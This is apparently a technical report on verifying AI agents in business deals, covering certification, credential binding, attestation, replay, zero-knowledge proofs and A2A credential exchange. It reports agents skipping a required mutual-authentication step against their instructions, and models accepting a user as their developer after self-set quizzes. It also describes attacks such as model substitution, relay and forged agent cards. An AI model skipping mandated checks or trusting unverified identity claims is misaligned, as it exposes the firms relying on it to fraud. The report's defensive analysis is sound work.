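Unlike a bond issuer, which could switch to a more generous rating agency, a vendor can't shop around for an AIUC-1 certificate because only AIUC issues them. But the vendor does choose its auditor and can choose another next year. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, which removes one conflict of interest but leaves that choice with the vendor. Sensiba tells prospective clients on its website that "relationships come before checklists". This is ordinary marketing for an accounting firm, but a verifier might prefer an auditor that puts the checklists first.

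AIUC's founders reply that lenient certification would hurt their own insurance business, because they would bear the losses on certified agents. Kvist told VentureBeat that insurers have an incentive to tell the truth. If an insurer overstates a risk, a competitor will sell cheaper cover, and if it understates the risk, it has to pay the claims and may go out of business. This would be a real improvement on credit ratings, because rating agencies did not have to compensate investors every time a highly rated bond failed.

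The size of the improvement depends on who pays the claims. In the same interview, Kvist said the balance sheets of big insurers would back the policies. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. A partner company issues the policies and pays the claims, while AIUC sets the prices and earns commission, part of which may depend on keeping claims low. If that is right, AIUC would lose some commission and perhaps the partnership over a bad certificate, but the partner would bear most of the loss. The partner therefore has a strong reason to check AIUC's tests, if it is able to. The chief executive of Testudo, a competing startup, told S&P Global that traditional underwriters have been paying generative AI claims without really understanding the risk.

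Insurance also does little to discourage harms that nobody notices. The buyer will complain if the sales agent invents a delivery date, but if the agent shows the pump manufacturer's drawings to a competitor, the manufacturer may never find out and so will never make a claim. The insurer's record would still look excellent, even though the agent had breached confidentiality, the property the manufacturer most wanted certified.

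AIUC has begun to involve older institutions. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AIUC announced a joint assurance certification with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used type of security audit that the AICPA governs. The AICPA's own reputation is now at stake, so it may press for stricter work. But the partnership does not by itself end AIUC's control over the test attacks, the certificate and the insurance. An insurer with no ties to AIUC would provide stronger evidence that certified agents are less risky if it ran its own tests and charged those agents less. *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, describes one candidate, a Canadian firm that works only on AI liability.

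### Why a weak test can be worse than none

Even an honest issuer has to worry about adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract the customers the seller least wants. An operator with a doubtful agent may need a certificate to find customers, while one with a good agent and loyal customers may decide that the audit isn't worth the money.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 agents are unsafe. All the unsafe agents apply for a certificate, but only half of the 900 safe ones do. The issuer therefore has 550 applicants, of which 18% are unsafe. Suppose also that 95% of safe applicants pass whichever test the issuer uses. The table compares a lax test, which 90% of unsafe applicants pass, with a stricter one, which 30% of them pass.

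| | Lax test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe agents certified | about 428 | about 428 |
| Unsafe agents certified | 90 | 30 |
| Unsafe share of certified agents | about 17% | about 7% |
| Unsafe share of uncertified agents | about 2% | about 13% |

With the lax test, 17% of certified agents are unsafe, compared with 10% of all agents. A purchasing agent that insisted on the certificate would run a greater risk than one that picked suppliers at random. It would be safest buying only from uncertified agents, since only 10 of the roughly 480 are unsafe. With the stricter test, certified agents are safer than average, as intended. Certified agents are as risky as the average agent when about 47% of unsafe applicants pass, so in this example a test has to reject more than half of the unsafe applicants for its certificate to indicate lower risk.

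Something like the outcome in the lax column happened with TRUSTe. In Edelman's study, websites with its privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it. A site with poor privacy practices presumably had more use for a seal than a well-known shop did, and TRUSTe had little reason to turn such sites away because they were paying customers.

AIUC-1 is much more demanding than the lax test in the example. It includes attacks on the agent itself, and an auditor reads the agent's logs. AIUC's staff also repair some agents before testing them, which the example leaves out. If they made half of the unsafe applicants safe, then even with the lax test, about 9% of certified agents would be unsafe. But only 5% of all agents would then be unsafe, so a certified agent would still be more likely to be unsafe than the average agent, even though everyone would be better off.

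A verifier needs to know what share of unsafe applicants pass. An issuer can't calculate this share from its own records, because it doesn't know which of the agents it passed were unsafe. An accreditation board could measure it by building 50 agents with known leaks, submitting them under the names of ordinary companies and counting how many receive certificates.

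## Tying the credential to the agent that is running

The testing firm's credential for the sales agent covers release 4.2, but the purchasing agent deals with whatever software is running on the castings firm's servers. An intruder may have copied the agent's private key to another machine. The castings firm may have switched to a cheaper model after the test, or given the agent a web browser that the testing firm never saw. In each case the credential's signature still passes verification.

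An issuer can bind a credential to four different things.

| Binding to | What the verifier can establish | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A key | The other side holds the private key for the DID in the credential | Someone has copied the key, or the software has changed |
| A model | A particular set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) produced the answer | The model has new tools or instructions |
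| A configuration | The agent has the listed tools, versions and permissions | Another model is running under the same name |
| A running instance | This process, with its own memory, is the one that somebody registered | The process has since read a malicious message |

Binding a credential to a key does not also bind it to a model, or vice versa. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which treats a hash of the model as one attribute of an agent's identity, points out that cloning a model does not copy the original agent's private key. The greater risk for the purchasing agent is that whoever has the key can sign messages written by any model, or by a person.

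*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every instance of an agent have its own identifier, even if it runs for only a few seconds. If the castings firm gave each of its five hundred instances a separate key, a thief who stole one key could impersonate only one instance.

### How the certificate covers the agent's tools

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a "capability-bound certificate" that stops working when the agent's tools change. It extends X.509, the certificate format that websites use. Besides the usual name, public key and dates, it contains the model's provider, name and version, limits on what the agent may do, and a hash of its capability manifest. The hash works like this:

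1. For each tool, the manifest lists an identifier, a version, a hash of the tool's code and the tool's permissions.
2. Software puts these entries into a standard order and format, so that the same set of tools always produces the same text.
3. The software computes a hash of that text with SHA-256, a widely used hash function, and the issuer signs a certificate containing the hash.
4. When the agent later asks for access to something, the verifier computes the hash of the agent's current list in the same way. If the two hashes differ, the verifier refuses.

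Suppose the sales agent's manifest lists a quote calculator and an order database. If the agent gains a web browser, the list has a third entry and the hash no longer matches. The agent then needs a new certificate, which a person or organisation has to authorise. The hash also changes if somebody replaces the calculator's code but keeps its name and version number. Customer messages are not part of the manifest, so new ones don't invalidate the certificate.

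Zhou makes this division because a language model receives tool descriptions and user messages as the same kind of input, although they affect security differently. The tools determine which actions are possible and rarely change, so requiring fresh approval for each change is practical. Messages influence which actions the agent chooses and arrive constantly, so Zhou has the parties keep signed records of them instead.

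An agent with ten tools that each change weekly would need about 520 new signatures a year. Each signature takes less than a tenth of a millisecond to compute, so the main burden is probably on the person who has to approve the changes. Zhou suggests approving a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool, but then nobody notices a harmful change within that range.

The certificate also has no field for the operator's standing instructions to the model. The castings firm could delete the sentence that tells its agent to keep different customers' drawings separate, and the manifest hash would stay the same. That sentence may be why the agent passed its confidentiality test, so an issuer should include a hash of the instructions too. Some tools are also so general that listing them reveals little. For example, a manifest can record that an agent is able to run code, but not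 what code it will run.

The comparison also depends on getting an accurate list. If the castings firm's own software supplies it, a dishonest firm could submit the old list while its agent uses the browser. Zhou's prototype places a gateway between the agent and its tools, which works if the agent has no other way to reach them. The gateway protects the castings firm well against an agent that picks up tools by itself, but it protects the purchasing agent only if somebody trustworthy runs it.

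Zhou verified the certificate's chain of signatures in 97 microseconds on an Apple M2 computer. A more private version lets the agent prove that it has a valid certificate and meets certain conditions without revealing its full list of tools, and checking that proof takes 13.8 milliseconds. Both checks are short compared with a typical tool call, which takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, but neither provides evidence of which model ran.

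### Closed-source tools and models

Zhou's manifest contains a hash of the source code for open-source tools, but only a hash of the public description (name, version and interface) for closed-source tools. Suppose the sales agent sends drawings to a commercial service that estimates casting costs. The service's owner could start keeping a copy of every drawing without changing the description, and the hash would still match.

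The certificate describes the model only by provider, name and version. In one of Zhou's tests, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 but the agent was configured to use Claude Haiku 4.5, and the software caught the mismatch by comparing the names. In another test, the agent declared the right model but returned text that an attacker had chosen. The agent passed the certificate check, and Zhou detected the attack only by running the declared model again on the stored input and comparing the results.

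Showing that the declared model produced an answer requires evidence about the computation itself. This evidence can come from hardware attestation, replaying recorded inputs, or a zero-knowledge proof.

### Hardware attestation

A secure processor computes a hash of the software it loads and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If the hash covers the model's weights, replacing the model changes the hash. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a model this way takes 1 to 1.3 times as long as usual.

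Attestation can also make a key harder to misuse. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, in June 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a sketch of a system in which a security chip measures each stage of a computer's start-up, and a separate server releases keys only if the measurements match. In the castings deal, the server could release the sales agent's private key only to a machine running release 4.2. If the server issued a new key each time an instance started, and that key never left protected memory, the key would identify one running instance.

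According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the verifier has to trust the chip manufacturer's root keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from clues such as timing. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip can sign false reports about any software. Song also notes that the method requires particular processors and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

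noze adds that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection that its H100 processors offer. This is a serious exclusion if the castings firm keeps the server in its own building, because the firm is the party that the purchasing agent wants to check. A report from a machine at an independent cloud company would be more convincing.

### Replaying recorded inputs

Replay needs no special hardware. An auditor runs the declared model on the inputs that the sales agent received and compares the outputs with the agent's recorded answers. The auditor needs the same version of the model and an authentic record of the inputs. In Zhou's scheme, the sender signs a hash of each message, so the sales agent can't later invent a question that fits its answer. Replay also reveals the conversation to the auditor, and it may contain trade secrets.

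*DiFR* (2025) describes how the auditor can feed the question and the recorded answer through the model together, instead of generating each answer again word by word. The model can then process all the tokens (words or parts of words) in parallel, which often gives three to five times the throughput of generating them.

The main difficulty is that a genuine model may give a different answer when it is run again on the same prompt. Computers round the results of arithmetic on fractional numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *LLM-42* (2026) identifies this as the system-level source of the variation. The order can depend on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. A tiny difference occasionally changes one token, and the rest of the answer may then diverge because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

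Zhou measured the effect on nine models from seven providers. Each model answered the same prompts repeatedly at temperature zero, a setting that makes it choose the most likely token every time. The study compared 15,120 pairs of answers, scoring each pair by the share of character positions at which the two texts matched. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent, with an average score of 0.987, and Kimi K2.5 was the least, with 0.169. Two answers from the same model scored 0.538 on average, while two from different models scored 0.114.

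The paper reports 5,400 calls, but nine models answering 100 prompts ten times each would require 9,000. The score also exaggerates small differences, since an extra word near the beginning shifts every later character out of position. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that a model will produce the same output every time just because its temperature is zero.

Replay is least reliable for the kind of text a sales agent writes. Zhou proposes a pass mark of 0.10 for prose, which is below the 0.114 average for two different models, so a substitute could pass many of the checks. Zhou's figures imply that even at 0.146, the best single pass mark across all the tasks, the share of honest repetitions that fail and the share of substitutes that pass add up to about 43%.

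Crude substitutions are easier to catch. When Zhou trained hidden malicious behaviour into three small open models, replay detected the altered versions about 99% of the time with ten prompts. Zhou leaves open how well replay would detect a substitute designed to evade it.

A better comparison can reduce the problem. *DiFR* has the provider and auditor share a seed, the number used to generate the model's random choices. The auditor then checks each token against the one the model would have chosen after the provider's preceding text, so an early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. An operator that hosts its own model can also make its outputs more repeatable. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, have adopted a method that adds numbers in the same order regardless of what other requests are running.

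### How much a run of passed checks proves

Zhou's bounded divergence theorem limits how often a substitute model that passes every replay check could differ from the declared one. Let *p* be the share of requests on which the substitute's answer would fail the comparison. If the auditor checks *n* randomly chosen requests, the probability that all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Zhou defines α as the significance level. In this setting, it is the risk the auditor accepts that a substitute worse than the limit will pass all *n* checks by luck. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to α and solving for *p* gives the limit, which Zhou calls ε:

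**ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)**

With α = 0.05, a substitute that differed on more than about 3% of requests would have less than a 5% chance of passing 100 checks in a row. With 1,000 checks, that 3% limit falls to about 0.3%.

For this to hold, the checks must be independent random samples of the requests the agent actually handles, and the model must stay the same throughout the period. The operator must not know which requests the auditor will choose. A sensible procedure is for the operator to commit to its full record of answers before the auditor draws the sample. If the auditor uses its own list of test questions, the operator could recognise them and run the declared model only for those.

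Even a small remaining share can matter. If the sales agent answers 10,000 messages a month, 0.3% is 30 messages, enough to leak 30 drawings. The limit also covers only differences large enough to fail the comparison. If somebody changes the 18 digits of a bank account number in a 1,000-character message, the two texts still agree at 98.2% of positions, but the €24,000 deposit goes to a thief. An auditor should compare prices, account numbers and file recipients exactly.

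The formula also requires every check to pass. A genuine model that fails 5% of its checks because of rounding has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 in a row. The formula is therefore useful mainly for models whose outputs are almost perfectly reproducible. For other models, the auditor needs a test that allows for the model's normal failure rate.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that a model with certain weights produced a given answer from a given input. The party running the model first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them, and then attaches a proof to each answer. The purchasing agent can check the proof without having the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer, but it still needs someone, such as the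 testing firm, to confirm that the committed weights are the ones that passed the test.

Until recently these proofs were too slow for models of useful size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it checks only a sample of the computation, which weakens the guarantee.

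*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a 32-billion-parameter model processed 4,096 tokens. The proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, more than 40 times as long as the computation itself, and costs about 6.4 cents. That is trivial for an €80,000 order, but would add $640 to the cost of 10,000 routine messages of that length. Each proof is about 135 megabytes. The proofs are not zero-knowledge and gradually leak information about the weights, so Solberg recommends them for models whose weights are already public.

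Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a 400-billion-parameter model with a proof of about 19 megabytes per request. By default, a proof checks only one token of a reply, but an optional policy checks every token by a looser standard.

Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, so that rounding can't vary. In Sable, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. A proof about the whole-number version is therefore no evidence that the original ran. The testing firm would have to test the whole-number version, and the castings firm would have to use it for its customers.

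Song avoids this by checking random samples of the original computation and allowing for rounding. As a result, with the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering this limit from 50% to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation, and Song's prover already needs 450 seconds of graphics-processor time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

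Some proofs are much faster but establish much less. Zhou describes one that takes 174 milliseconds and proves only that two texts are similar, so the verifier still has to trust whoever reran the model to produce the second text.

### Recording the model or recording how to check it

Huang and colleagues propose storing a hash of the model's core parameters and software version in the agent's DID document or in a credential. The testing firm could then record which weights it tested, and anyone with the same file could confirm the match. But the castings firm could leave the hash in place and run a different model. If the hash is in the DID document, the castings firm can also write the hash itself, without outside confirmation. Xu and colleagues' AgentDID is somewhat stronger, because the issuer tests for the claimed model and checks access to the declared tools before signing. These checks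 establish only what the agent was using on the day of issue.

The Agent Identity Document in *VET Your Agent* also records how a verifier should check each component. Grigor and colleagues' example, for a trading agent, lists the model, GPT-4o, and the address of OpenAI's server. It includes hashes of the programs that build the requests and read the replies, and the public key of a notary whose signature the verifier should look for. It also names a committee of seven that vouches for the data in the agent's price feed.

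The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole Agent Identity Document, so changing the model, a tool or a method of checking creates a new identifier. This makes changes hard to hide, but an agent updated weekly would lose the connection to its history every week. A DID stays the same when the document behind it changes, so the castings firm could keep one DID as a lasting name and attach a signed credential that points to the current Agent Identity Document.

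*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) binds the agent's private key to the model much more tightly by computing the model's weights from the key. The castings firm can't do this if it uses an existing language model, because those weights come from training.

### When a provider hosts the model

The castings firm probably rents its model from a provider and never sees the weights, so it can't hash them. It can get a hardware report from the provider's machines only if the provider offers one. Song lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as using a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, cutting off earlier parts of the conversation or allowing less reasoning.

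The castings firm can at least prove that it passed on what the provider's server returned. Grigor and colleagues do this with Web Proofs. A notary, which is a separate server, helps set up the encrypted connection between the firm and the provider and signs a commitment to the exchange, but can't read the messages. The firm then shows the purchasing agent the relevant parts of the exchange and hides the rest, including its password for the provider's service.

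This requires trust in both the notary and the provider, and it slows the agent down. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a direct request took 4.6 seconds. With a Web Proof, the first message in a conversation took 5.3 seconds and the 32nd took 8.9 seconds. The relative slowdown was greater for faster models, with the 32nd message taking up to eight times as long as a direct request. Forwarding the messages through a secure processor adds only about 1% to 20% to the response time, but the processor handles them in readable form, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data such as market prices.

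A Web Proof also doesn't show that an answer is recent or that the castings firm has revealed all the answers it received. The firm could ask the model for a price five times and present the highest one with a valid proof.

Statistical tests can provide some evidence about the model behind the provider's address. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, detected providers that sent 10% of requests to a different model. The test needed a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes of local computing. It also met its false-alarm target on all 26 ordinary honest services. But the tester needs a local copy of the model to score the answers, and the castings firm doesn't have one if the weights are secret. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) also cites research by Cai and colleagues that found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions.

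Resellers can also substitute a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to well-known models, to see whether they supply the models they claim. A Web Proof would identify the server that gave the answer, so the purchasing agent could see that the castings firm had used a reseller.

The provider could also sign a receipt with the model's version and hashes of the request and answer. Song objects that such a receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. The objection is sound when the customer suspects the provider, but the purchasing agent mainly wants to check the castings firm. The provider has no obvious reason to help the firm deceive a pump manufacturer, so its receipt would be useful evidence against a substitution by the firm.

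With a rented model, the castings firm's credential should state what nobody has checked:

```
tools:      manifest hash sha256:7d1e..., checked at an outside gateway
model:      name and version as stated by the provider
weights:    not independently checked
evidence:   Web Proof available for each price and deposit request
```

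## Presenting and checking credentials when two agents meet

The purchasing agent usually learns of the sales agent from its Agent Card, the file that A2A agents publish about themselves. The castings firm puts the card on its website at a standard address ending in `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must list the agent's name, description, version, connection addresses, protocol features, data formats and skills. The provider's name, login requirements and signatures are optional.

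A signature protects against someone replacing an agent's card with a false one. *Card Signing*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit AG2, explains that a false card could send requests to another host, drop a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks. Software checks the signature by putting the card into a standard format and fetching the key identified in the signature, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes. The signature can also give the key's web address, so the purchasing agent needs its own rule about which addresses to accept. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a false card and give the address of their own key. AG2 has separate options for signing and checking, so a firm could sign all its cards without any customer checking them.

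A genuine signature doesn't confirm that an agent has the skills it advertises. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) assumed that everyone obeys version 1.0 of the protocol and switches on every optional safeguard, and they still found 11 weaknesses. In one, a rogue agent advertises false skills, receives confidential data with its tasks and returns invented results, and the protocol reports no error. A fraudster could collect the manufacturer's drawings this way by publishing a card for a foundry that doesn't exist.

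Zhou suggests attaching the agent's certificate to the card in an optional field. This is convenient, but anyone can download the card and copy the certificate, so the sales agent still has to prove that the certificate belongs to it.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the two agents meet on 21 September 2026, a week after the confidentiality test. The steps below follow the procedure in Xu and colleagues' AgentDID and add checks of the recipient, scope and revocation.

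1. The purchasing agent generates a fresh random number and sends it to the sales agent, along with a list of the claims it needs.
2. The sales agent puts the number and its credentials into a presentation, addresses it to the purchasing agent and signs it with its private key.
3. The purchasing agent looks up the sales agent's DID, finds the public key and checks the presentation's signature.
4. It checks that the presentation contains the number it just sent and names it as the recipient.
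5. It checks the issuer's signature on each credential and looks for the issuer on its list of accepted issuers.
6. It checks that the subject of each credential is the DID that signed the presentation.
7. It compares the claims with the deal, including the release, the type of data and the amount of money.
8. It checks that no credential has expired and that no issuer has revoked one.
9. It decides what it will do with this agent.

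The presentation in step 2 might look like this:

```
from:         did:example:sales-agent
to:           did:example:purchasing-agent
challenge:    8f41c0...27
credentials:  confidentiality test (signed by the testing firm)
              sales authority (signed by the castings firm)
signature:    z5TRM2...8bQe (made with the sales agent's key)
```

Each check is there because of a particular attack.

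| Attack | What the fraudster does | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Changes 60 disclosures to 2 in a test result | The testing firm's signature no longer matches |
| Invented issuer | Sets up a "testing firm" with its own key | The issuer is not on the accepted list |
| Theft of a credential | Copies the sales agent's credentials | The fraudster can't sign as the DID they name |
| Replay | Records a presentation and sends it again later | It contains an old random number |
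| Relay | Forwards today's number to the real sales agent and passes back the answer | The answer names a different recipient |
| Misuse | Shows a genuine credential for another release or a smaller order | The claims don't cover this deal |

Relay attacks are harder to stop than the table suggests. The fraudster poses as the sales agent to the manufacturer and as an ordinary customer to the castings firm, so the answer it passes back is fresh and genuine. Naming the recipient in the answer exposes the fraud only if the sales agent knows whom it is answering, so the sales agent has to check the other side's credentials too.

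A fraudster can get around even this by forwarding both presentations unchanged. Both agents' checks then pass, because each has authenticated the other. When the sales agent later sends its deposit request, the fraudster can replace the bank account number. To prevent this, the agents can sign every important message with the same keys they used to sign their presentations, or they can put fresh encryption keys in those presentations and use them to encrypt the rest of the conversation.

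Lotfi and colleagues found a related weakness in A2A. The protocol gives each conversation an identifier but doesn't link that identifier to an owner, so another authenticated client can insert a task into the conversation and access the information already in it. The castings firm's software should check that every message comes from the party that opened the conversation.

None of these steps stops a thief who has the sales agent's private key. Xu and colleagues limit the damage by giving each agent two keys. The agent signs presentations with an operational key, while only an administrative key can change the DID document. A thief with the operational key can impersonate the agent until the operator replaces that key, but can't lock the operator out.

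Even if every check passes, the limits in the two credentials mean the purchasing agent should withhold the drawings, and should also withhold the €24,000 until a manager has approved the order. The sales agent's authority ends on 31 December, so if the deposit request arrives in January, the purchasing agent has to ask for a new credential.

AgentDID then adds two checks of the agent's current condition. First, the verifier sends a small job, such as summarising a text, fetching today's date and computing the text's hash. The answer shows whether the agent is online, how quickly it responds and whether it can get such work done, although it could have passed the job to another agent. Second, both agents hash their records of the conversation and compare the results. A match shows that the sales agent's software has the whole record, but its model may have received only the last few messages.

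### Zhou's four phases

Zhou's procedure handles a chain of certificates, in which a trusted root certifies a firm, the firm certifies an agent, and the agent may certify another agent. The verifier runs the procedure when an agent asks to use something sensitive, such as a password or a payment account.

```
function verify(chain, request, current_tools, trusted_roots):

    # Phase 1: signatures and limits
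    if the issuer of chain[0] is not in trusted_roots: DENY
    for each later certificate, and the one before it:
        if its signature fails under the earlier one's key: DENY
        if its limits are NOT within the earlier one's limits: DENY

    # Phase 2: tools
    if SHA256(canonical(current_tools)) != manifest hash
       in the agent's certificate: DENY

    # Phase 3: sensitivity
    if the request is more sensitive than the agent's
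       certificate allows: DENY

    # Phase 4: revocation
    if the agent's certificate has been revoked: DENY

    ALLOW
```

Without the "NOT" in phase 1, the verifier would reject every proper certificate, because Zhou's rule requires an agent's limits to fall within those of whoever certified it. These limits cover the most sensitive access the agent may have, how many further levels of agents may follow, which models it may use and how many requests it may make.

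Anyone implementing this outline also has to fill several gaps. Phase 1 checks the name on the first certificate but verifies signatures only from the second one onwards. A forger could put a trusted root's name on a fake first certificate and sign the others correctly, so the software must verify the first one with the root's own key. The certificates contain start and end dates, but none of the phases compares them with the current date. Phase 4 checks only the agent's own certificate, although the certificate of the firm above it may also have been withdrawn.

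Phase 3 is easy to implement backwards because Zhou's sensitivity levels run from T0, the most sensitive and reserved for people, down to T3, the least sensitive. Software that treated a higher number as a higher level would refuse a T1 agent a T3 password and let a T3 agent use a T0 one.

The procedure doesn't use a random number either, so by itself it would accept a copied chain from anyone who also supplied the right list of tools. The verifier should therefore run it after the challenge and signed answer described above.

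### When language models ran the exchange

Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, built an exchange of this kind at the Technical University of Berlin and had language models run it. They created two security domains, representing two organisations, with two agents in each. One domain used LangChain and the other AutoGen, both toolkits for building agents. Agents from different domains communicated over A2A. The agents' DID documents were on BCovrin, a public test ledger (a shared record that is very hard to alter unnoticed) run by the Province of British Columbia.

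The agents had two kinds of credential. A basic credential, issued by the software that deployed the agent, stated little more than that the holder was an agent. A rich credential added a role, abilities or permissions. To get one, a new agent showed its basic credential to an issuing agent in its own domain, and the issuing agent showed its credentials in return. Agents in the other domain couldn't check a basic credential because they had no access to its issuer's public key, so only rich credentials worked between organisations.

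Ordinary software tools created and checked the signatures. The language models handled the other steps by following written instructions. They decided which tool to call, what to send to the other agent and when they had finished.

The paper refers to five OpenAI models but names four: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model went through three processes.

| Process | Task | Runs per model | Completion with GPT-4.1 |
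|---|---|---|---|
| I | Two LangChain agents authenticate each other and one issues a rich credential | 100 | Low |
| II | Two AutoGen agents do the same | 100 | Nearly all runs |
| III | Agents from the two domains authenticate each other over A2A | 10 | Nearly all runs |

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues say every model had room for improvement. The gap between the first two processes is striking because the instructions were largely identical. The researchers attribute part of the gap to differences in how the toolkits connected the models to their tools. The third process had too few runs to establish reliability, since even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate of about a quarter.

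Some agents forgot data they had already received and asked for it again incorrectly. Others completed the authentication and then waited indefinitely instead of requesting the credential, or disagreed with their counterpart about which step came next. In several cases a model dropped or misspelled a required field while passing on a credential, so the signature check failed. Some checks failed through no fault of the models, because the software couldn't retrieve the online vocabulary that defined a credential's terms.

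Failures like these waste time but don't let in an impostor. In one run, however, the agent requesting a credential and the agent issuing it agreed that one-way authentication was enough, and the issuer handed over the credential, even though their instructions required authentication in both directions.

This happened once in roughly 800 runs that involved issuing a credential, across the four named models. At that rate, a service with 10,000 such meetings a day would have about 12 cases daily. The experiment also didn't include an attacker, who could try hundreds of ways of suggesting that the agents skip a step.

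Calls to the models, made one after another, also took up nearly all of the time, while looking up DIDs and running the tools took less than 1%. The A2A conversations had an additional delay at the end that Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues couldn't explain. Each credential went through the models several times as JSON, which uses more tokens than ordinary prose. Models that received a faulty message sometimes asked the other agent to try again without being told to.

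The researchers had two reasons for letting the models decide. A language model can interpret claims written in free text, so organisations don't have to agree on a fixed format first. It can also adapt the procedure to the situation, for example by using one-way authentication where appropriate. In the security incident, the models used one-way authentication where it wasn't appropriate. The researchers concluded that the practical use of this design is "at least questionable" and planned to handle credentials in fixed code instead.

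The models in the experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones would probably misspell fewer fields and lose track of the procedure less often, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them. AgentDID, the closest later test, measured speed and cost. Xu and colleagues reported delays of seconds and blockchain fees of under a dollar on a test network, but these results give little indication of whether a model would skip a step.

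### Models that set their own identity test

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that newer models solve the problem. In the study, a user told each of five models that it was talking to one of its developers. All five replied that they couldn't verify this. The user then asked each model to write ten questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, answered them, and asked for a verdict.

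| Model | Response to the request for a test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to set one | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Asked questions, but said they could test only knowledge | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Set a test | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Set a test | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Set a test | Accepted the user as its developer |

The answers combined published information with detailed engineering explanations. Some questions asked for secrets, such as an undisclosed dataset, but the models had no record to check the replies against. Qwen still welcomed the user back to the team. Llama went further and described internal settings that it claimed to see directly, without evidence that it could.

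When Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether the new status gave the user any extra access, both answered no. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model's description of its permissions is weak evidence of what it would do with a payment tool. The study is also small, apparently with one conversation per model, and Llama 3.2 is old.

A fraudster could try the same approach on the purchasing agent by claiming that their credential server is down and offering to answer questions about the castings firm instead. They could probably find the answers to any questions about furnaces and alloys on the firm's website. If the purchasing agent then wrote "supplier verified" in its notes, another program might later read the note and pay the deposit.

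Abbas and Xu therefore want every identity record to state who confirmed the identity, how strongly they confirmed it, and when the confirmation expires, in fields that no model can write to. Sensitive tools should rely on that record rather than on the conversation.

### Dividing the work between code and model

Both studies support the same design. Fixed code should generate the random number, check the signatures, compare the claims with the manufacturer's rules and store the result. The tools that send drawings or pay deposits should look up the stored result themselves, so that the model can't release anything just because it has concluded that a supplier is trustworthy. If any step fails or is missing, the code should refuse to release anything.

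The credentials needn't pass through the model. The code can keep the files and give the model a short summary, such as "confidentiality test: valid, attached files not covered". The model then can't misspell a field, and the exchange uses far fewer tokens. The code should also keep local copies of the vocabularies that credentials use because, like the Berlin prototype, it would fail if it couldn't retrieve one.

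The model can still decide when to approach a supplier, explain a refusal to an employee and read notes that don't fit any field, provided that such notes can only make the purchasing agent more cautious. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan a version in which the model also decides whether to share credentials under the organisation's privacy policy and interprets free-text claims to establish trust. Letting the model decide what to share seems acceptable for harmless credentials, but letting it interpret free-text claims would again allow a stranger to gain the agent's trust with a well-written sentence.

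### Proving a claim without showing the whole credential

A full credential may reveal more than the castings firm wants a new customer to know, such as its agent's list of tools. Zhou's more private version uses BBS+, a signature scheme that lets a holder prove parts of a signed list while hiding the rest. Here is how the sales agent could prove that somebody tested it this quarter:

1. The testing firm puts the release, the tools, the test's name and scope, the result and the date into a list and signs the whole list once.
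2. The sales agent chooses which entries to reveal, for example the test's name, its scope and the result.
3. It computes a zero-knowledge proof that it has the testing firm's signature on a list containing those entries. The proof also covers the purchasing agent's random number, so nobody can reuse it.
4. It adds a proof that the hidden test date is no earlier than 1 July 2026.
5. The purchasing agent checks both proofs with the testing firm's public key. It learns that the test took place this quarter, but not the exact date or which tools the agent has.

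Producing such a proof took about 14.7 milliseconds in Zhou's benchmark. Basic BBS+ can only reveal or hide an entry, so step 4 needs an additional kind of proof. The testing firm could remove that need by signing "tested in the third quarter of 2026" as a separate entry, which the sales agent would reveal.

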